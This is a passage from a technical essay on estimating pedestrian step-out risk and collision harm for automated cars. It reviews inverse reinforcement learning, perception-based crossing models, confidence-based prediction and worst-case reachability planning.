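A driver who settles on 45 km/h reveals an E of about 2.7 cents, compared with about 6.8 cents at 40 km/h and about 18 cents at 35 km/h. Observing these speeds is more informative than observing a choice between 50 and 30, because each speed corresponds to one value of E instead of a lower limit. An error of 5 km/h in the speed changes the inferred E by a factor of about two and a half.

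But E is still the product of the harm and her estimate of how likely a step-out is, so an observer can't work out either one from her speed alone. The gridworld has the same problem because a slip there sends the piece in a random direction. If only a quarter of slips lead over the edge, the loss implied by level 5 is 185 instead of 46. The IRL program could correct for this because it had the rules of the game. To make the same correction, an engineer watching drivers would have to know what each driver believed about the pedestrians.

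### Separating fear of the event from dislike of the outcome

Risk-sensitive IRL tries to infer those beliefs along with the costs. Ordinary IRL assumes that people minimise the average cost of what might happen, using the true probabilities. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, replaced this assumption with a set of probability distributions, the risk envelope. They model a person as judging each action by the distribution in the envelope that makes it look worst:

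judged cost = the largest value, over all distributions q in the envelope, of the sum of q(event) × cost(event).

A person is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst event if it contains every possible distribution. Someone who minimizes conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, falls between these extremes. Each action an engineer observes rules out some envelopes. In an artificial one-step problem with a known cost function, the estimated envelope came close to the true one after about 20 observations.

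The researchers then asked ten people to follow an erratic car in a driving simulator as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car did nothing (30% probability), accelerated (30%), braked (30%) or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They had about a minute to get used to the simulator, then drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

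Some drivers followed closely, while others stayed far back and braked in advance. One especially cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind on average. According to the model, this driver acted as if the leading car would brake with a probability between 50% and 85%, when the true probability was 30%. The model predicted the driver's behaviour about 22% better on average than a risk-neutral model did, though it sometimes predicted braking too early when the cars were far apart.

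This difference affects the estimate of severity. If the whole cost of a crash depended on the leading car braking, an engineer who assumed the true 30% would need a cost 1.7 to 2.8 times as high to explain the same caution. But the experiment cannot show that the driver feared braking more than crashing, because the cost function had no separate term for a collision, only a cost that rose smoothly once the gap fell below 2.5 metres. A strong dislike of crashing could therefore appear in the results as a high weight on braking.

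When the cost function is also unknown, Singh and colleagues work with products, each multiplying the weight on an event by the weight on a type of cost. They recover the two factors approximately by requiring each set of weights to add up to one. This can work when an event has several consequences. For example, braking by the car ahead also affects comfort and following distance, and a driver's response to those everyday costs reveals how likely she thinks braking is. But a pedestrian stepping into the road matters to her almost entirely because somebody may get hurt, so there is no everyday cost from which to infer the probability separately.

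*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses models of decision-making from behavioural economics, and demonstrates its method on a gridworld and on passengers' responses to ride-sharing prices. Singh and colleagues object that such a method requires engineers to choose the form of people's attitude to risk in advance. This is a demanding requirement when modelling pedestrians at the kerb, because their attitude to risk may depend on how they learned about the danger.

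### Drivers who have never seen it happen

Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, in which people read the odds, from decisions from experience, in which they learn the odds by trying. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments that compare the two. In one, people choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds take the sure loss, but most who learn them by sampling take the gamble, as if the rare loss deserved less weight than its probability gives it. This difference in choices, called the description–experience gap, averages 13.3 percentage points for rare events with probabilities of 5% or lower. Hertwig and Wulff give crossing the street as an everyday example of deciding without stated odds.

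Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, found that making a rare loss extreme weakened people's tendency to underweight it but did not remove it. In their experiment, 250 students repeatedly chose between pictures of doors and then saw the result of each door. One choice was between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the game. In the second half of the experiment, participants chose the risky door 79% of the time. In another group, where the rare bad result was winning nothing instead of 40 points, participants chose the risky door 91% of the time.

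Mason and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with a model in which people recall three past outcomes and pick the option with the better average. If a loss happens 10% of the time, three random draws will miss it 73% of the time. A driver would almost never remember an event that happens once in 100 million passes, however many passes she recalled. If she acts as though step-outs were ten times rarer than they are, an engineer who uses the true rate will infer a tenth of the harm she has in mind. In the gridworld, this would look like a drop of 3.3 levels of carefulness.

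New drivers learn about pedestrians stepping into traffic mainly from instructors and warnings, so they may give the risk too much weight. An engineer could then conclude that beginners value a pedestrian's life more highly than experienced drivers do, when the two groups differ only in the probability they act on. The evidence is indirect, because Mason and colleagues used small sums of money and odds of one in ten. *Experience and rationality under risk* also cautions that researchers first defined the description-experience gap by people's choices, not by the weights they placed on probabilities. A difference of 13 percentage points in choices therefore cannot be used to correct for a driver's beliefs.

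### When traffic rules and habit look like care

Traffic law affects speed independently of what drivers think about harm. In the example above, 40 km/h implied that the expected harm was 6.8 cents. If 40 is also the speed limit and the driver would otherwise have gone faster, her speed shows only that the expected harm is at most 6.8 cents. A driver who goes very slowly past children because Austrian courts require it may be thinking of the child, the fine or both. A driver who has slowed at the same corner for twenty years may be doing it out of habit, without weighing anything.

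In *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations*, Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) studied how drivers respond when an object hides part of the scene. They asked 24 people from Honda's research institute to drive a simulated car past a parked van or lorry. In 30% of the runs, a pedestrian walked out from behind it. The researchers varied the size of the parked vehicle, how far it stood in the road and whether there was oncoming traffic, and recorded the car's speed and position on the road.

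The drivers steered away from the parked vehicle before they could see anyone, which is the kind of signal that carefulness-based IRL needs. On a one-way road they began to move over 36 to 40 metres before the vehicle, but on a two-way road with oncoming traffic they waited until they were 13 to 16 metres away. Moving over was riskier on the two-way road because it meant entering the opposite lane, but the hidden pedestrian mattered just as much. An engineer who left out that added risk would wrongly infer that drivers cared less about the pedestrian there.

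The demonstrations were also poor evidence of how much care is enough. All but one of the drivers hit the pedestrian at least once, even after a practice run in which people stepped out from behind vans. Parashar and colleagues trained their model only on runs without a collision, but no pedestrian appeared in 70% of runs, so the training data could include runs in which a careless driver was lucky. The drivers' behaviour is also weak evidence of how they would trade time against a real death, because a simulated collision injures nobody and the 30% step-out rate is 30 million times the break-even rate.

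*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) describes a method that infers risk from much more ordinary behaviour, using videos of people to see which places they avoid and where they make small detours. It estimates the risk of each part of the scene a robot sees by combining this evidence with prior assumptions from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. The prior could help with severity, because people may walk around a puddle and an open manhole in the same way, while written descriptions distinguish wet shoes from a broken neck. The severity estimate would then depend on how well the vision-language model reflects what people have written, and the detours would add little.

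### Asking about crashes that have not happened

A person can judge a collision without having caused one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that generates imaginary behaviour and has a user assess it before a machine acts in the real world. An engineer first trains a model of how the environment works, for example on data from random actions. The program uses this model to construct four kinds of behaviour: behaviour on which its current reward estimates disagree, behaviour it rates very highly, behaviour it rates very badly, and behaviour unlike any the user has already labelled. The user labels each step, the program updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

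In a simple navigation task, having users label imaginary behaviour clearly helped the machine avoid rare harm. The machine started far from a trap during training but close to it in the test. Methods that used labels only for behaviour from the training environment never learned that the trap was dangerous, and the resulting machines failed 75% of tests. The method that used imaginary behaviour learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its machine never entered one. The users were computer programs that always gave the right label, so the results do not show how reliably people would answer.

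Asking people to judge simulated outcomes can separate severity from frequency, because someone who watches a simulated car hit a pedestrian can say how bad the collision is without estimating how often it happens. Reddy and colleagues had users label each step good, neutral or unsafe, and fixed the reward for each category beforehand, so they did not measure severity this way. A scraped bumper and a dead child would both be labelled unsafe and carry the same penalty. The researchers note that users could give numerical rewards instead, but the difficulty would then be getting consistent numbers from people.

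### Harm that the designer never considered

Inverse reward design starts from a reward function that an engineer has written and treats it as evidence of what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explain the idea with a robot designed for dirt paths and grass that later comes across lava. The designer never thought about lava, so whatever her reward function implies about it is an accident. The method assumes that

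P(written reward, given the true one) is proportional to exp(beta × true value of the resulting behaviour in training).

Here beta represents the designer's competence at writing rewards. If the training environment contains no lava, possible true rewards that differ only in how they treat lava lead to the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer one over another. The robot learns that the designer preferred dirt to grass but remains uncertain about lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same assumption about designers.

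Uncertainty about the reward does not change what the robot does if it maximises the average reward over all the possibilities, because it then behaves as though the average were the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it sample possible reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In their tests, 5% of the new terrain was lava, and this robot entered it less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when its sensors had no separate signal for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the goal. The cautious one had to infer the possible rewards from terrain already sorted by the classifier, which made it harder to work out where the written reward was unreliable.

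This makes the robot cautious but gives it no information about how bad lava is. The worst reward function in the sample reflects the range of penalties the engineer considered possible at the start. Suppose a car's designer tested it only on empty roads, and the possible penalties for a step-out range up to 5 billion dollars. Planning for the worst of them lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 billion, although nobody has learned anything about pedestrians. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that such a robot avoids good surprises, like an unexpected pot of gold, as readily as bad ones. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential.

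The result also depends on what the robot compares each route with. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with some baseline features among the ways to compute a cautious policy. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the robot's starting position as the baseline, the robot tended to stay where it was when its estimates were very uncertain. When they used typical behaviour from training, the robot tried to reproduce that behaviour, which worked best in their tests, where the new maps resembled the old ones. A car using the first baseline might not pass a pedestrian at the kerb at all, while a car using the second might drive past at 50 km/h because it had done so on an empty road.

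## Predicting pedestrians as roughly rational people

Even with an exact figure for the harm of a collision, a planner needs a probability for the step-out. In the noisily rational model, much smaller differences in beta than those in the grocery-store example can change that probability completely. Suppose the gap in value between staying and stepping out is 16, on a scale where an everyday choice between two slightly different routes has a gap of 1:

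| Beta | How often people pick the better everyday route | Probability of a step-out | Expected harm per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67% | 1 in 73,000 | 68 dollars |
| 1 | 73% | 1 in 8.9 million | 56 cents |
| 1.2 | 77% | 1 in 218 million | 2 cents |

Slowing down costs five cents, so the planner keeps its speed if beta is 1.2 and slows if beta is 1. If beta is 0.7, the harm at stake is worth more than two hours of a driver's time. Yet people's observed route choices would differ by only a few percentage points across these three values of beta.

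An engineer can measure beta precisely without observing anyone near a moving car. After 10,000 everyday choices, the 95% interval around a beta of 1 runs from about 0.96 to 1.04, which determines the implied step-out rate to within a factor of two. Counting 10,000 passes in which nobody stepped out would show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that one value of beta describes both how people choose a route and how they behave in front of cars. This is the same kind of extrapolation as estimating the rate from near misses, but it relies on behavior much less like stepping into traffic.

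The estimate also leaves out differences between people. If 1% of pedestrians have a beta of 0.7 and the rest have a beta of 1, the average step-out rate more than doubles, but the share of everyday decisions in which people choose the better option falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. How often the modelled person makes a decision is also an arbitrary setting. If she makes a new decision ten times a second during the two seconds in which a step would count as a step-out, her chance of stepping out rises twentyfold, to about 1 in 440,000.

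### People who have not seen the car

The noisily rational model treats a step-out as a bad choice by someone who knows that a car is coming. But people also step out because they have not seen the car. An engineer can represent this with a second term:

P(step-out) = P(seen) × P(step-out if seen) + P(not seen) × P(step-out if not seen).

If 1 person in 10,000 has not seen the car and a tenth of those people step out, the second term is 1 in 100,000, about 90 times the risk from noisy choice at a beta of 1. Both shares are invented, but inattention alone would justify slowing down unless their product were at least 1,000 times smaller.

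Lowering beta to 0.72 would give the right total without the second term, but it would also imply that everyone picks the worse everyday route 33% of the time instead of 27%, which the data on ordinary walking would contradict.

It would also give wrong predictions when the danger changes. Suppose a faster car raises the gap in value from 16 to 20. With a beta of 0.72, the predicted rate of step-outs falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1.8 million, because the modelled pedestrian has more to lose. People who have not seen the car don't respond to its speed, so the true rate would still be about 1 in 100,000. The right remedy also depends on the cause, since sounding the horn can help someone who is looking the other way but does little for someone who has seen the car and misjudged the risk.

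An inattentive person can be perfectly rational. If someone wants to cross and believes the road is empty, stepping out is their best action. An engineer could therefore model inattention with the usual formula and a value function that leaves out the car. Fisac and colleagues' method could include this as one of several possible modes of behaviour that it tracks alongside beta. They give distracted, cautious and aggressive drivers as examples, but they did not test a distracted mode, and the engineer would still have to supply its probability.

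### Beta as confidence in the model

Because Fisac and colleagues treat beta as confidence in the human model, their robot has to estimate it continuously. Their program starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each of about ten possible values of beta. Whenever the robot observes a movement, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in beta ∝ old belief in beta × P(observed movement, given beta).

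The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the program rescales the results so that they add up to one. A movement that the model gave a low probability shifts the belief towards low values of beta.

The program then predicts where the person could be at each future moment, averaging over the possible values of beta. A low beta spreads the prediction over a wider area. For each point on a candidate path, the planner adds up the probabilities of all the positions where the person would be close enough to hit, allowing for the drone straying from its plan, and rejects the point if the total exceeds the 1% cap. This limits the risk at each moment instead of over the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

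Fisac and colleagues tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replaying them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive program with two others that kept beta fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When people walked straight to a goal included in the drone's model, all three programs did about equally well. In the second setting, people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than either of the others. In the third setting, people also walked to a goal missing from the drone's model. The adaptive drone came about as close to them as the others did but finished several seconds faster. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person.

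These results show that adapting beta can improve both safety and speed, at least when the drone is slow and people's walking reveals the model's mistake. The walks were replayed, so the people could not react to the drone, and the researchers measured safety by the smallest distance between person and drone. Sixteen walks per setting were too few to check a collision rate anywhere near the break-even rate at the kerb.

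### What standing still reveals

The program has very little information about a pedestrian standing at the kerb. A simple version allows only two values of beta, 1 and 0, and starts by treating them as equally likely. At each observation, the person almost certainly stays if beta is 1 and has a 50% chance of staying if beta is 0, so each observation of her standing still doubles the odds in favour of 1. After 20 observations, or two seconds at ten a second, the predicted chance that she steps out at the next one has fallen from 25% to 1 in 1.7 million.

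That confidence is unjustified if she is reading her phone. Standing still is good evidence that she isn't moving at random, but almost no evidence that she is paying attention, because inattentive people stand still too. Under the shares above, nine in ten people who have not seen the car stay put for the whole pass, so watching someone do so lowers the chance that she is unaware only from 1 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000.

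When the person does step out, a long record of standing still can delay the machine's response. After 20 observations of the person standing still, one step into the road leads the machine to assign an 81% probability to a beta of 0. After 30, the same step leaves the odds at about 240 to 1 in favour of the model that failed to predict it. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting the probabilities drift slowly back towards equal, so that old observations count for less.

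But the drift also makes a car cautious around everyone. If the two-value program returns 1% of the way to its starting belief before each observation, the predicted chance of a step never falls below about 0.5%, which is 500,000 times the break-even probability. The engineer who sets the drift rate, a seemingly technical detail, is in effect choosing how often the program assumes people behave unexpectedly.

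### How long it takes to notice a mistake

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly a confidence-based predictor can detect that its model of a person is wrong. They treated the predictor's belief as a state that the person's movements control. Working backwards from a 90% belief that the model had failed, they computed the shortest sequence of movements that could produce it. The duration of that sequence is a lower limit on the predictor's reaction time, because a real person does not try to reveal the mistake as quickly as possible.

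The simulated person walked around a bookstore at 0.6 metres a second, and the predictor assumed she was heading for the door. Starting from equal belief in a beta of 1 and 0, it needed between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where she began. A car at 50 km/h covers 12.5 metres in the shorter time and 38 in the longer. The simulated robot observed her about every 0.45 seconds, so this took two to six observations. A faster sensor might shorten these times, though she would move less between observations.

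Detection was quick in the open space near the door, where the person could walk away from the door, but slow in a cramped corner, where every possible movement was consistent with heading for it. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots be more careful around people in such places. A similar problem arises at the kerb, where someone waiting for a bus, someone waiting for a gap in traffic and someone about to step out without looking may all stand in the same spot.

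Detection also took longer when the predictor began with more trust in its model. To move from equal odds to 90% belief in the alternative, the combined observations must be 9 times as likely under the alternative as under the model. From a starting belief of 1 in 10,000, they must be about 90,000 times as likely, which takes roughly five times as many equally informative observations. Starting the predictor with a realistic, small probability of inattention therefore makes it slower to recognise inattention when it occurs.

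One response is to wait for enough evidence before relying on a prediction. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a car turning left across the path of another car that might go straight or turn. A planner that prepared for both possibilities throughout was safe but made little progress. One that committed to a prediction after a third of a second often crashed unless its initial belief was right. The researchers computed the longest time the planner might need to become 90% sure, assuming the other driver's movements stayed reasonably consistent with her goal. A planner that prepared for both possibilities until then kept an average distance of more than half a metre between the cars and ended about half as far from its destination as the one that never committed. This works because the other car has to reveal its direction as it enters the junction. A pedestrian can stand at the kerb indefinitely,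 so there is no similar limit on how long the planner might have to wait.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adds a confidence estimate to a neural network that predicts how cars will move. When confidence falls, the program widens the network's predicted range of steering and acceleration. In one of the two test scenes, a stationary car begins a U-turn in front of an automated car travelling at 21 metres a second. The network predicted that the stationary car would stay still or move off slowly. The automated car detected the conflict 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time when it used the confidence estimate, but without the estimate it detected the conflict at 10 metres and the cars collided.

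As with a pedestrian at the kerb, the danger in this scene comes from someone who was at rest. But the confidence estimate could gain two seconds because a turning car takes several seconds to cross the road, whereas a pedestrian can be in front of the car in about one. Nakamura and Bansal also tuned the low-confidence setting by hand on the same two scenes, so the distances show that the method can work but are little evidence of how often it would.

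### Cues before the step

A car could look for signs of inattention before a person steps into the road. Gaze, phone use, age and running all seem relevant. Unlike the others, running is a movement towards the road. Someone who runs six metres to the kerb at 3 metres a second is visible for two seconds before reaching it, unless something hides them. Age matters partly because children may be more likely to step out once they have failed to notice a car, so it can change both shares in the inattention term.

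How much a cue helps depends on how much more common it is among people who have not seen the car than among people who have. Suppose 90% of those who have not seen it are looking down at a phone, compared with 20% of everyone else. Seeing someone look down at a phone then raises the chance that she has not seen the car by a factor of 4.5, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,200. This does not change the decision, because the car already had reason to slow down for everybody.

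A cue that lets the car keep its speed would be more useful. Suppose a camera system classifies 60% of attentive people as looking at the car, and wrongly does the same for 1% of people who have not seen it. A person classified as looking has a 1 in 600,000 chance of being unaware and about a 1 in 6 million chance of stepping out through inattention, which is still 17 times the break-even risk. To reach break-even, the system could misclassify only about 6 in 10,000 unaware people, and the risk from noisy choice would remain.

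Engineers have trained many networks to predict whether a pedestrian will cross, using posture, appearance, earlier movement and the surrounding scene. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and notes that accuracy can drop when a network is used on another data set or in another location. Nearly everyone who crosses has judged that it is safe, so a network can score well by recognising people who intend to cross and still be poor at recognising those who will step in front of a car.

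The calculation requires the frequency of each cue among people who stepped out and among people who did not. An engineer could estimate both from a few hundred step-outs and a few hundred ordinary passes at similar kerbs, which is far less data than measuring the step-out rate itself would take. The result would show which pedestrians are most likely to step out, but not the average rate of inattention from which the calculation starts.

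### Deriving mistakes from the limits of perception

Other researchers try to explain why people misjudge traffic, instead of using beta to represent every mistake. *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions* (Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) models people who weigh progress towards their goal against effort and the discomfort of a possible collision. They change their behaviour once enough noisy evidence for doing so has built up. A momentary misjudgement therefore need not make them step out, as it would if they chose afresh at every instant. However, the criteria for a realistic model were loose. For two pedestrians on crossing paths, Lin and colleagues accepted settings in which they came within a metre of each other in up to 5% of simulations.

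Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, derived mistakes from noisy vision. Their simulated pedestrian judges a car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears. For someone with eyes at a height h, a small error in that angle causes an error in distance of approximately

distance error ≈ distance² × angle error ÷ h,

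with the angle in radians. At an eye height of 1.6 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree misplaces a car 25 metres away by about 0.7 metres, and one 50 metres away by about 2.7 metres. The simulated pedestrian combines successive glimpses into an estimate of the car's position and speed. It also has an aversion to looming, the rapid growth of an approaching object in the visual field. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find the best time to cross given these limits.

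They compared the model with 20 people in a virtual-reality experiment. Each person stood at a zebra crossing while a car approached at 25 or 50 km/h, starting 2.3 to 6.9 seconds away. The car either kept its speed or braked to a stop. Participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, and the headset then moved their viewpoint across the road. The experiment produced 280 trials.

With both noisy vision and an aversion to looming, the model reproduced four patterns known from earlier studies:

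- People are more willing to cross when the car will take longer to arrive.
- At the same time to arrival, they are more willing to cross in front of a faster car.
- When a nearby car is giving way, they start earlier if it approached slowly.
- They also start earlier if it stops further away.

A version of the model with perfect vision and no aversion to looming showed none of these patterns and took every safe gap immediately. Its average crossing times differed from people's by 2.9 seconds, compared with 0.34 seconds for the full model. The full model did nearly as well, at 0.36 seconds, with the same two settings for everyone.

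The second pattern matters most at the kerb, because a faster car does more harm. An engineer who modelled pedestrians with perfect vision and a larger penalty for faster collisions would predict that they are less willing to cross in front of faster cars. The model's pedestrians do the opposite because they are making the best of poor eyesight, though Yueyang Wang and colleagues admit that they cannot fully explain why. The evidence from their participants is also weaker for this pattern than for the first. The effect of speed on whether people accepted a gap fell just short of statistical significance, but people crossed clearly earlier in front of faster cars when the time to arrival was 4.6 seconds.

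Explaining mistakes as errors of perception still requires an assumption about how often large errors occur. Suppose a person steps out if she judges a car to be at least 3 seconds away, the car is really 2 seconds away, and her errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of her errors is 0.2 seconds, she steps out about once in 3.5 million encounters. If it is 0.25 seconds, she does so about once in 32,000. Raising the standard deviation by 25% thus has about as large an effect as lowering beta from 1 to 0.7. The advantage of this explanation is that researchers can measure errors of perception separately and predict where they will be largest, whereas beta only summarizes past choices.

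The experiment also excluded inattention by design, because each trial began when the participant turned to look for traffic. Nobody could be hurt, and participants pressed a button instead of walking, so they could not stumble or change their minds as real pedestrians do. The researchers fitted and evaluated the model on the same 280 trials, which are too few to show how often people make a mistake that occurs once in millions of encounters.

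Wang, the virtual-reality study's first author, models more of the crossing in a later doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The thesis adds the effort of walking and then trains pedestrian and driver models together. The combined model reproduces yielding and smooth speed changes similar to those in recordings of real traffic. The thesis also uses a human-like pedestrian model to tune the braking of a simulated automated car.

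The 2026 model by Ruofeng Wang and colleagues lets a simulated pedestrian stop, walk, run or step back at any point in a multi-lane crossing. The pedestrian chooses an action every 0.3 seconds and carries it out after a delay. The model reproduces the four patterns from the virtual-reality study and six more. Its pedestrians hesitate at the kerb, accept shorter gaps after a long wait, turn back after starting, and run or retreat from danger. They also tend to cross in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is dense. Most of these comparisons test only the direction of an effect. The increase in running with denser traffic was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

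The simulated pedestrians were hit in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3% of 2,000 for the standard pedestrian in the same driving simulator. Even at the lower rate, someone who crossed four roads a day would be hit about twice a week, and Ruofeng Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is still higher than in real traffic.

The researchers' choice of rewards helps explain this. The simulated pedestrian loses 120 points for being hit and 12 for each minute of waiting, so a collision is as bad as a ten-minute delay. Reaching the other side gains it 40 points. Leaving aside smaller rewards and penalties, a pedestrian about to run out of time does better on average by crossing whenever the chance of being hit is below 25%. A larger penalty would presumably reduce collisions, but the collision rate would still depend on the penalty the researchers chose. It would measure human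 risk only if they had independent evidence for that penalty.

Such a model can still help test whether an automated car copes with people who hesitate or turn back. To use it to predict step-outs, researchers would need to compare it with real collisions, for example by checking whether it reproduces how collision frequency varies with speed, traffic and age. Neither the virtual-reality study nor the 2026 model includes such a check. The 2026 model also covers only marked crossings, while the person at the kerb may step out anywhere along the street. Its simulated pedestrians keep track of the two nearest approaching cars in every lane, up to 70 metres away, so none of them ever steps out because they forgot to look.

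## Planning for the worst case, and limiting it to what is reasonably foreseeable

A planner can guard against a pedestrian stepping into the road without predicting whether she will. It calculates everywhere she could reach at top speed and keeps the car clear of those places. This worst-case planning assumes nothing about what people know or want, so it protects those who forgot to look as well as those who have seen the car. It also makes the car drive very slowly. Engineers, standards committees and courts have therefore excluded some of the things people could physically do from the worst case, and at the kerb each exclusion rests on an assumption about how people behave.

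### Everywhere a person could be

A person's reachable set contains every position she could occupy at a given future moment. If her top speed is the only limit, the set is a disc whose radius is that speed multiplied by the time. Suppose she stands 1 metre from the strip of road that the car will cover and can move at 1.5 m/s, an ordinary walking pace. She can be in the car's path in 0.67 seconds. A car that takes 0.5 seconds to react has 0.17 seconds left for braking. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and must have stopped before she can get in front of it, its highest permissible speed is

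8 × (1 ÷ 1.5 − 0.5) = 1.3 m/s,

or about 5 km/h.

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, used a more lenient condition. Their car may still be moving when the person enters its path if it can stop before reaching her. It may also carry on if its front will pass before she gets there. This doubles the speed limit in the example to about 10 km/h. They leave out people who run into the side of the car, since no choice of speed prevents that.

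Giving the person more room raises the speed limits far more than better brakes would. If the car passes 2 metres from the person instead of 1, the strict limit rises from 5 to 24 km/h and the lenient one from 10 to 48 km/h. Doubling the braking power at 1 metre would only raise the strict limit to 10 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues likewise treat sideways distance as the most important protection, but oncoming traffic and narrow streets often prevent the car from leaving more room.

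Even these limits rest on an assumption about people, because a person can move much faster than 1.5 m/s. IEEE's working group collected published pedestrian speeds that include a maximum of 4 m/s for jogging and 12.4 m/s for running. A jogger at 4 m/s covers the metre in a quarter of a second, before the car has begun to brake, so the car fails the test at any speed above zero. An engineer who plans for the worst case still has to choose which pedestrian speed to plan for.

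Crawling is also expensive. Driving the 125 metres past the kerb at 5 km/h takes 90 seconds instead of 9, and the lost time is worth about 68 cents. If crawling averted 5 million dollars of harm per step-out, it would pay only when a step-out was likelier than 1 in 7.4 million, whereas slowing to 30 km/h paid at 1 in 100 million. Crawling would avert more harm than slowing to 30 km/h, but even if it averted twice as much, its break-even probability would be about 1 in 15 million.

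### Robots that freeze

In a crowd, people's reachable sets overlap until they cover every way forward, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve it, because people walking side by side may leave no gap even if the robot knows exactly where each of them is heading. Pedestrians get through dense crowds because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting all the paths together, including the robot's own, and giving a low probability to any combination in which two of them collide.

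A model of this kind would predict that a person at the kerb keeps out of the way of an approaching car. That is a good prediction if the person has seen the car, but someone who hasn't seen it cannot make room. Assuming cooperation therefore solves the freezing problem by bringing back the assumption that worst-case planning was supposed to avoid. This may be acceptable for a robot at walking pace, which can edge forward and stop if people don't move aside, but a car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop, with the reaction time and brakes assumed above.

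### Leaving out unlikely actions

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019), Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues looked for a middle course between the full reachable set and a probabilistic prediction. Their program starts with a human model that assigns a probability to each action, such as the noisily rational model. It discards every action whose probability falls below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible. Then it computes everywhere the person could reach by any sequence of the remaining actions. As it looks further ahead, it also works out how each action would update the human model, and hence which actions would pass the threshold next.

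Moderate errors in the probabilities do no harm with this method, because an action that the model puts at 20% when the true figure is 60% stays in the set either way. In one example, the program modeled a person as walking to one of two goals, but she walked straight ahead between them. A standard probabilistic predictor gave too little weight to the middle path, and the simulated robot collided with her. The trimmed set included that path because walking straight ahead was fairly likely under either goal. Bansal and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a small wheeled robot with a human participant.

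They state that this protection holds if every action that is likely enough for the real person is also likely enough under the program's current beliefs. The computed set then contains every position the person can reach through actions above the probability threshold.

This condition fails for the inattentive pedestrian in the earlier example. She has a 10% chance of stepping out, but a program that cannot detect whether she has seen the car estimates the chance at about 1 in 100,000. That estimate is far below a threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the car does not guard against the step, even though her actual chance of stepping out is well above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a threshold can make the predictions overly optimistic. The examples they describe use thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3, which would discard anything as rare as a step-out.

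Lowering the threshold makes the car depend on the estimates that are hardest to obtain. If the threshold is 1 in a million and beta is 0.7, the pedestrian from the earlier table has a 1 in 73,000 chance of stepping out, so the planner treats stepping out as just as possible as standing still and slows the car to a crawl. If beta is 1, her chance of stepping out is 1 in 8.9 million, and the car drives past at full speed. A planner that multiplied probability by harm would slow the car to 30 km/h in both cases.

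The result also depends on how the engineer divides up time. A 1 in 200,000 chance that a person steps out within two seconds is above the threshold if the program treats the two seconds as a single decision. If it predicts ten decisions a second, each carries a chance of about 1 in 4 million, and the program ignores them all.

One could instead report how much of human behaviour each set captures. Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, describes worst-case reachability as often overly conservative and builds nested sets, each with a stated probability of containing the person's path. In tests with eight people steering simulated vehicles, these probabilities ranged from 75% to 100%. Each probability is the share of recorded paths that stayed inside the set, so 100% means only that nobody in the experiment left it.

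### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Designers can also exclude behaviour by rule, without estimating its probability. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such a system, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company. They rejected accident counts as proof of safety because gathering enough data would take too much driving, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They also noted that absolute safety is impossible, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape if the other cars close in.

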